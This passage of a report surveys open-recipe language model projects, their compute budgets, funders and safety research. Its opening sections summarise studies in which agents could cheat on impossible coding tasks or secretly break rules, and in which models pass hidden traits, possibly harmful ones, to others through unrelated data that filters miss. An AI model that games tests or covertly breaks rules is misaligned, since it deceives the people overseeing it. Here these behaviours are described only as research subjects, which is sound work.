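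On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On more realistic conversations, the two models trained on text about AI usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. In one test, the model trained on text about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on text about good behaviour. When the models worked as agents and could cheat on impossible coding tasks or secretly break rules, their average scores did not differ significantly.

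OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply make a model more aware of safety problems, which would help it learn from later training. Tice and colleagues' odd result with badly behaved AI fits this explanation. If so, what each story is about matters more than its moral.

The negative result applies to one set of documents. Anthropic reports that a related method, model spec midtraining, did reduce misbehaviour by agents when followed by training on aligned behaviour. The combination worked better than the later training alone at every amount of data the researchers tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. OpenAI gave its models no safety training after the documents, which could explain part of the difference. Documents may work better as preparation for later training than as a replacement for it.

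### Traits that pass between different models

The synthetic text in all these experiments could also pass on traits of the model that wrote it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Harmful behaviour could spread the same way, and a filter that looks for suspicious words would miss it.

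The original explanation assumed that the teacher and student started from the same weights. Training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output would then tend to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved and pass on the preference. If this were the full explanation, a developer could avoid the problem by using synthetic text from an unrelated model.

EleutherAI's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences could pass between models that differed in starting weights, data order, training corpus, size or architecture. The study also compared checkpoints and found that the ability to pass on a preference develops separately from the ability to pick one up, so one model may influence another without being influenced in return.

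Subliminal trait transfer matters for open recipes because Olmo 3, K2-V2 and Apertus 1.5 all learned from text written by other developers' models, and using a different model family no longer looks like a complete protection. But the effect is also unreliable. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, an independent project, tested it on PolyPythias, a later set of Pythia models. The set includes ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model with different starting weights and data orders. Only two of the five versions tested were much good at either passing on or picking up an interest in entertainment. Transfer was not clearly stronger when the teacher and student had the same starting weights.

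The PolyPythias study required no new pretraining because someone else had already paid for the repeated runs. The models' training differed only in its random choices. Commercial models usually differ in so many ways that a similar comparison would be hard to interpret.

### What outsiders need to run these experiments

EleutherAI runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI and lists it among its programmes for the wider community. The accelerator is for work on building safety into downloadable models during pretraining, the approach that *Deep Ignorance* tested.

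Processor time is the main expense in these experiments. Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects, lists a 2026 proposal from a team led by two researchers in Britain. The team wants to apply post-training methods at five points during pretraining, first to models with 1.7 billion parameters and then to models with 3 billion. The budget is $772,950, of which $742,500 is for 247,500 hours on H200 chips. The listing shows no bids.

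To save money, the researchers propose training two base models of each size, saving checkpoints after every fifth of the run, and branching the experiments from those checkpoints. Excluding an allowance for failed runs, training the base models takes only about a tenth of the planned hours, while finishing the 72 branches takes more than four-fifths. Free checkpoints from another project would therefore barely reduce the cost, so an accelerator that wanted to enable this kind of study would have to provide a lot of processor time.

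### From 7 billion parameters to much larger models

Training each 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Marin's largest model took roughly 110 times as much, and it is far from the most capable model available. Whether the safety results carry over to more capable models probably depends on the method.

Data filtering adds proportionally less computation for larger models, because the computation needed to check a document stays the same while the computation needed for training grows with model size. If the classifier adds 0.83% to the computation for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it would add less than 0.1% for one with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text.

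Its effectiveness is less certain. A filter that misses one hazardous document in a hundred will let through ten times as many from a corpus ten times the size. Larger models also memorize more of their training data, as the Pythia memorization study showed. The weakness that *Deep Ignorance* found with prompts should get worse too, because more capable models are better at finding and combining information. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss reportedly did not work, but the company has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the model's size or the filter was the cause.

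Nobody knows whether methods that add good examples need a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training text as models get larger. Tice and colleagues used a 1% share, or 5.5 billion tokens. The same share of the 15 trillion tokens used for Apertus would be 150 billion, which is far more expensive to generate. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that larger models revert more strongly to behavior learned in pretraining, which would make good early behavior more valuable. OpenAI's results are less encouraging, but its experiment used a different model, fewer synthetic tokens and much more reasoning training, so the results can't be attributed to size alone.

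Small models also limit what researchers can test. The models that Tice and colleagues trained could choose between two described actions but could not carry out long tasks with tools. The researchers trained several weak models instead of one capable model so that they could compare more kinds of data.

Researchers could now test the late-stage methods on a larger open model for about the price of one of those small runs. Ai2 published the Olmo 3 checkpoint from before midtraining and the midtraining data. Repeating one midtraining run of the 32-billion-parameter model would take at most 18,400 GPU-hours, or about $50,000. A full *Deep Ignorance* experiment at that size would cost far more, since each filtered model would need close to a million GPU-hours of pretraining, or about $2.7 million.

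## How the projects compare in money, computing and staff

Researchers can branch only from checkpoints that someone has already paid to train. The six projects have very different backers, and the largest run took about 75 times as much computation as EleutherAI's largest. The FLOP figures below cover only pretraining and equal 6 × active parameters × tokens.

| Project | Main funders | Source of computing | Stated motive | Largest run (FLOP) | What it released | Status in December 2026 |
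|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Foundations and AI companies | Google, CoreWeave, Stability AI, public supercomputers | Let outsiders study how models work | Comma 7B, 8.4 × 10²² | Data, code and weights, plus 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model | Active, about 15 staff |
| BigScience | French state, Hugging Face | Jean Zay, a public supercomputer | Train a large model under public scrutiny | BLOOM, 3.9 × 10²³ | Weights, code, logs and checkpoints, but only 223 of 498 parts of the data | Ended in 2022 |
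| Ai2 | Fund for Science and Technology, NSF, Nvidia | Clusters hosted by Cirrascale, public supercomputers | Open every stage of development to study | Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 32B, 1.1 to 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Data, code, checkpoints and logs for every stage | Pretraining a new Olmo |
| LLM360 | MBZUAI, backed by Abu Dhabi | University clusters and commercial clouds | Make model research reproducible | K2-V2, 5.1 × 10²⁴ | Nearly everything for K2-V2; no midtraining or post-training data for K2-Horizon | Active, released K2-Horizon in September |
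| Swiss AI Initiative | ETH Board | Alps, a public supercomputer | Offer a sovereign, open alternative to commercial models | Apertus 70B, 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Weights, checkpoints, code, logs, and scripts that rebuild most of the data | Active, promising Apertus 2 |
| Marin | Open Athena, the Huangs' foundation | Google, then Nvidia chips hosted by CoreWeave | Share the whole research process, including failures | Marin 535B, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Data, code, logs and failed experiments, with widely spaced checkpoints | Active, finished its largest pretraining run in November |

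EleutherAI built Comma with several partners. Ai2's entry is a range because the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 trained on about half a trillion more tokens than Olmo 3.

### The distance to commercial models

The companies with the strongest models of 2026 don't publish how much computation they used, so outsiders estimate it from chips, electricity and training time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. That is 80 times the largest Apertus run and 200 times Marin's. The estimate includes a lot of reinforcement learning, which the table leaves out, so the gap in pretraining alone was smaller. But the estimate is more than a year old, and the gap to the leading models has probably grown since.

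The models that companies give away are much closer to the nonprofit and academic models in training compute. Alibaba trained Qwen3 32B on about 36 trillion tokens, which works out at 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than Apertus. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss, compared with 1.4 million for Olmo 3.1 and about 6 million GPU-hours for the larger Apertus model.

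Similar amounts of computation can produce very different models. In Ai2's tests, Qwen3 32B scored 95.4 on competition mathematics and the first Apertus 70B scored 36.2. Much of that difference comes from Qwen's reasoning training, but Apertus was also 19 points behind on general knowledge. Better data and post-training probably explain most of the gap, and improving them takes more experiments and more staff.

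### What a project pays for besides the final run

ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* lists expenses from Ai2's tax filings of $43.6 million in 2021 and $145.4 million in 2024. Ai2 estimates that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which is less than 2% of the 2024 figure. At the same rate, all the GPU-hours behind the Olmo 3 family, including experiments, would have cost about $17 million, or 11%. The comparison is rough, since Ai2 did much of the work in 2025 and has many other programmes.

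Salaries are Ai2's biggest expense. They took $55 million, or 56% of its spending, in 2022, the latest year for which ProPublica gives a full breakdown. Senior AI researchers are expensive even at a nonprofit. In 2024 the chief executive received about $2.1 million, and seven other people received more than $700,000 each.

Salaries are a large expense even at junior rates. Ai2 advertises a postdoctoral position, *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, at $159,650 a year. If Ai2 paid each of Olmo 3's 30 core contributors only that much, their salaries would total $4.8 million a year, well above the cost of the final run. On the same assumption, Marin's ten full-time employees would cost $1.6 million a year, compared with roughly $4 million for the processors in its largest run. Marin therefore needs a large donation of computing each time it trains a big model, but it must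 pay salaries every year, even when it has no processors.

The price of a training run leaves out some of the computing. Morrison and colleagues report that Ai2 generated Olmo 3's synthetic data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. To have the same data, another group would need 4.9 million hours on similar chips, or it could reuse the data Ai2 published.

Post-training is also becoming more expensive. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the post-training specific to the reasoning version took 96,561 GPU-hours, compared with 7,128 for the version that answers directly. Reinforcement learning, including failed and exploratory runs, used 1.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $3.8 million at the October 2026 rental price. Morrison and colleagues expect this share to grow as developers train models to use tools and carry out longer tasks.

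Storage is cheap by comparison, but its costs continue after training ends. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model is more than a terabyte. Storing a hundred such checkpoints would cost around $26,000 a year at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, and downloads could add much more. Hugging Face hosts most of these projects' files, so it pays many of those costs.

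Maintaining a project takes staff to update the training code for new chips, answer questions, fix errors in the data and replace dead links. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, even government agencies rely on the training libraries that EleutherAI maintains. Maintenance rarely produces a new model or an impressive announcement, so it is a poor fit for a grant or a gift of processors tied to one training run.

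### Private philanthropy

Paul Allen and the organizations that manage his fortune have supported Ai2 since 2014, longer than any other funder has supported one of these projects. Their money gave Ai2 time to learn from several generations of models but did not leave it with large reserves. Its net assets at the end of 2024, $81.5 million, would have covered less than seven months of that year's spending. Since 2023 Ai2 has filed the tax form for private foundations, a US legal category for charities without broad public support.

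The wishes of Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, therefore matter a great deal. The fund reportedly prefers practical projects, which fits the background of its leader, Lynda Stuart, a physician and scientist who, according to GeekWire, previously ran a protein-design institute. The fund also supports a biological design programme. Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence* promises open models and datasets from that programme too, so the fund has not turned against openness.

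The fund's size may partly explain its shift towards individual proposals. US law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which is $155 million for a $3.1 billion fund. Ai2 alone spent nearly that much in 2024, and the fund also supports bioscience and environmental work.

Applied projects can keep a general model in use without paying for its successor. For example, the postdoctoral researcher in Ai2's advertisement will combine a model such as Olmo with data from individual brain cells to study Alzheimer's disease. If every funder preferred this kind of work, scientists would have more tools built on Olmo, but no one would be funded to train the next model.

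A change in a philanthropic funder's plans can affect a project before any funding ends. At Ai2, an expected change reportedly contributed to staff departures while all its 2026 programmes were still funded. Researchers who hope to train large models need to know that funding will be available in two or three years.

EleutherAI has several smaller backers, so it depends less on any one of them, but it also has smaller reserves. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, an undated profile, lists revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000, which would last less than four months if spending matched revenue.

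### Government grants and public supercomputers

The OMAI award gives Ai2 five years of funding, a long commitment for this field. It also makes the institute less dependent on Allen's estate, as GeekWire noted when the award was announced. The award averages $30 million a year, enough to rent about 1,250 H100s around the clock at October 2026 prices if none of it went to salaries or university partners.

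NSF expects scientific results in return, starting with new materials and predictions of what proteins do. It also connects the award to the White House's AI policy and to America's "global AI dominance". Most scientists who use Olmo probably care little about that second aim, but it may protect the project while the government treats open models as a matter of national competition. NSF could still end the five-year award early if priorities change. In 2025 it cancelled more than a thousand grants, many because they no longer matched the administration's priorities.

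Public supercomputers offer far more processing than most grants could buy, but normally only for a fixed period and without funding for salaries. The centres that run them want results from many fields, so language-model projects have to share the machines with climate and physics research. Ai2 has used this kind of support to supplement its own clusters. *OLMo* (2024) credits the European supercomputer LUMI and Harvard's Kempner Institute with making experiments for the first OLMo model possible.

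If an application for more computing time fails, a project keeps its finished model but can't train another. Whether it survives until the next application depends on who employs the staff. BigScience had no employees of its own and ended after one model. ETH Zurich and EPFL employ researchers regardless of the outcome of any one application, which gives Apertus a much better chance of continuing. But the ETH Board's current support runs only to 2028, so the Swiss programme will soon have to justify its funding again.

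### State-backed universities and donated processors

MBZUAI pays for staff and computing at LLM360, so the project does not have to assemble a new coalition for every model. Neither the university nor its institute has published an end date for this support. Abu Dhabi's economic and political goals for the project could last for decades.

LLM360 has no obvious replacement for its government backer. If the government lost interest, the project would need more computing than any foundation that supports EleutherAI could easily buy. The government might also prefer secrecy if it became more interested in the project.

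Some university projects get less support than MBZUAI's, which benefit from the UAE government treating model-building as national policy. Marin began at Stanford, one of the world's richest universities, but had only one full-time engineer until Open Athena took over.

Company donations are usually the least secure source of computing. Marin trained partly on chips that Google could reclaim, and CoreWeave's processors reached EleutherAI many months late. The Huangs' foundation is supporting Marin's computing for one year. This support is technically philanthropy, but Marin receives processors instead of money and has to use them within that year.

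The donors' interest in promoting their hardware rarely conflicts with publishing a recipe, but it can influence which chips a project uses. A project that loses its donor may need months to adapt its code to different chips.

Having several sources of support is safer than relying on one, especially if one source pays the staff and another supplies the processors. Ai2 and Marin both have such a mix, but Nvidia or its chief executive's family is an important source for each. A change in the company's or the family's priorities could affect two of the five surviving projects at once.

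### Whether a nonprofit should try to keep pace

Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and Hilf said the board had to consider whether trying to match them was the best use of philanthropic money. The same donations could pay for work on climate, conservation or health, where fewer companies are competing.

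The numbers support Hilf's argument about extreme scale. At the speed Ai2 achieved on H100s, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 460 million GPU-hours. At the October 2026 price, they would cost $1.3 billion, nearly nine times Ai2's total spending in 2024 and about two-fifths of its main funder's assets. Experiments could multiply that cost several times, and the resulting model would only match what a company had achieved the year before.

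Some funders reached a similar conclusion earlier. Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network, one of EleutherAI's backers, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that "you can't play on the capital expenditure turf". He wanted donors to pay for "seat belts and catalytic converters", such as tools that detect deepfakes or audit AI models. Lucy Bernholz, who directs Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, said foundations should put safety testing ahead of helping charities adopt AI.

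Ted Schmitt, who leads conservation work at Ai2, argued in the same article that a nonprofit should avoid work that companies will do anyway and look for gaps. That rule is sensible, but it could be an argument for Olmo. Companies will certainly keep building capable models, but they have shown much less interest in publishing every document, checkpoint and log, which is what Ai2 adds.

Hilf's objection also applies only to the largest models, which none of the six projects has attempted to build. All the computing for Olmo 3 would cost about $23 million at October prices, less than 2% of the cost of a single training run the size of Grok 4's. A foundation can agree with Hilf about the largest models and still decide that another Olmo is worth funding.

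### Open recipes as research infrastructure

Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo before leaving Ai2, described Ai2's best work as "research infrastructure" in a farewell post on Interconnects. A published recipe lets researchers elsewhere investigate precise questions about training that Ai2 would never have time to answer. On this view, a foundation should judge Olmo as it would a telescope, by what others learn from it, and Olmo can succeed even if it is weaker than a commercial model.

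The safety studies that use Olmo and Pythia are good evidence for this. NSF's funding of OMAI is too, because it comes from a programme for shared research infrastructure that is too large for an individual grant and too small to be a national facility. Lambert also reports meeting many graduate students at a leading university who were building on Olmo, though an anecdote from one of its developers is weaker evidence.

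Lambert also argues that open projects train researchers and give the public experts who understand how models work but have no financial stake in selling them. Biderman makes much the same case for EleutherAI. Nobody has measured this benefit, but it would disappear quickly if everyone with experience of a large training run worked for the same few companies.

Open recipes, like other infrastructure, go out of date. Lambert admits that fully open post-training recipes are falling further behind commercial ones. Researchers can still use Pythia to study memorization, but not to find out how reinforcement learning affects a model that works on a task for hours. The projects therefore don't have to match the largest commercial models, but their methods do have to stay similar to the ones companies use. Nobody has worked out how large a model that requires, or how often it needs replacing.

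### The ATOM Project's case for American funding

Lambert also started the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, to persuade Americans to invest in open models. It grew out of an earlier idea called the "American DeepSeek Project". Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* presents the ATOM Project as a community movement and says that Lambert is not raising money or founding an organization.

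The ATOM Project recommends that the United States maintain several laboratories, each training open models with at least 10,000 of the latest GPUs. None of the six projects has resources on that scale. The ATOM Project argues that China already has at least five laboratories whose open models equal or surpass the best American ones. In its view, catching up would help fundamental research, increase the American share of the AI market and make the country's technology more secure.

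The campaign seems to have become more ambitious. *Can America Catch Up?*, an It's FOSS article about the launch, quotes Lambert as asking for "at least one lab" of this size. It lists early supporters including Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 leading GPUs would cost at least $100 million, according to Slashdot. At the October 2026 price for H100s, $100 million would rent that many for five months. Renting them for a full year would cost about $240 million, eight times OMAI's average annual budget.

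A laboratory running 10,000 H100s all year at Ai2's speed would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). If experiments took 82% of that, as they did for Olmo 3, about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would remain for final runs. That is almost three times the largest Apertus run but only about a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The ATOM plan would still leave open laboratories behind the leading companies, but it would let them study models much closer to current ones.

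However, ATOM's economic and political goals do not always require a full recipe. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) measures the adoption of about 1,500 open models, including those from Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta became leaders in open models while keeping their training data private. A government that cared mainly about market share could pay a company to release weights without the data. Safety researchers would benefit from a stronger model to examine, but they could not search its data or retrain it from scratch. Funders who want researchers to be able to do so need to require the release of data and checkpoints in the grant agreement.

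### What small controlled models can do

A cheaper alternative is to train many small models under closely matched conditions, as Ai2 did with Olmicro, whose largest model has only 2.7 billion parameters. In its announcement, Ai2 suggests that researchers branch from a checkpoint to test a different recipe or compare two designs while keeping everything else the same.

*LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose a training mix, shows what a modest budget can train. It reports the training times below for single models based on Olmo 2's design. The costs are based on the October 2026 H100 price, but the researchers used GH200 chips, which may cost more.

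| Model size | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 billion | 0.2 | $0.55 |
| 100 million | 3.2 billion | 1.7 | $5 |
| 1 billion | 32 billion | 233 | $640 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1,700 | $4,700 |

The LinMix researchers could train more than a thousand models at the smallest size for about the price of a single model with a billion parameters. The whole project used about 51,000 GPU-hours, worth some $140,000, and a third of that went to preliminary work and failed jobs. A university group could cover the total with an ordinary research grant.

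Small models also make it easier to repeat experiments. A group that can train a billion-parameter model 20 times can measure how much results vary by chance, whereas most of the experiments on larger models had only one run of each version. For studying how data affects learning, repeated runs may be more valuable than a bigger model.

A small suite can't show whether an effect survives at larger sizes. Even LinMix tested predictions from its smallest models on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The best way to divide money is probably to run many small experiments and an occasional large one to check which findings still hold. Large projects such as Olmo can provide both the large run and the recipe for the small experiments.

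### Whether companies could replace these organizations

Some companies now publish much more than weights. The best examples are Hugging Face, with its SmolLM models, and Nvidia, with its Nemotron family. Donors and governments may therefore not need to pay for open recipes.

Hugging Face comes closest to replacing a nonprofit. For SmolLM3, released in July 2025, it published the data sources and their proportions, the code and settings, intermediate checkpoints, training logs, and a long guide to the experiments behind the model. The main limitation is that SmolLM3 is small, with 3 billion parameters. Training it on about 11 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as EleutherAI's largest run but about a sixth as much as Ai2's.

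Hugging Face also has a commercial reason to continue, because it earns money when more people build and share open models. Its recipes have already supported safety research, including the *Safety Pretraining* experiments. For studies that need a small, modern model, Hugging Face can do much of what EleutherAI once did alone.

Nvidia works on a larger scale. It trained the 12-billion-parameter base model behind Nemotron Nano 2 on 20 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Ai2's largest run. Nvidia released most of the training data for that model. When it announced Nemotron 3 in December 2025, it promised to release the weights, software, recipes and all the data it had the right to redistribute.

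That promise excludes any text that Nvidia could train on but not share. As with the private portion of BLOOM's corpus, a researcher who finds no trace of a passage in the public data cannot conclude that the model never read it. Nvidia has also mostly released base and finished models, without a dense series of checkpoints like Pythia's or Amber's. In its comparison tables for Olmo 3, Ai2 groups Nemotron Nano with the open-weights models.

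Legal risk makes this hard to fix. Copyright owners have more to gain by suing a company worth trillions of dollars than a small nonprofit, so Nvidia's lawyers have good reason to hold back anything legally doubtful. Some nonprofits take more risk, but EleutherAI's experience with the Pile shows that they can't ignore the law either.

Companies and nonprofits already divide the work. Marin trained its first model mostly on web datasets from other groups, including Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, and published its mistakes in far more detail than companies usually do. Nvidia benefits when open models increase the use of its chips, whether it builds the models itself or helps others build them. If Nvidia decided that Nemotron was enough for this purpose, Ai2 could lose a partner that is providing half of OMAI's budget.
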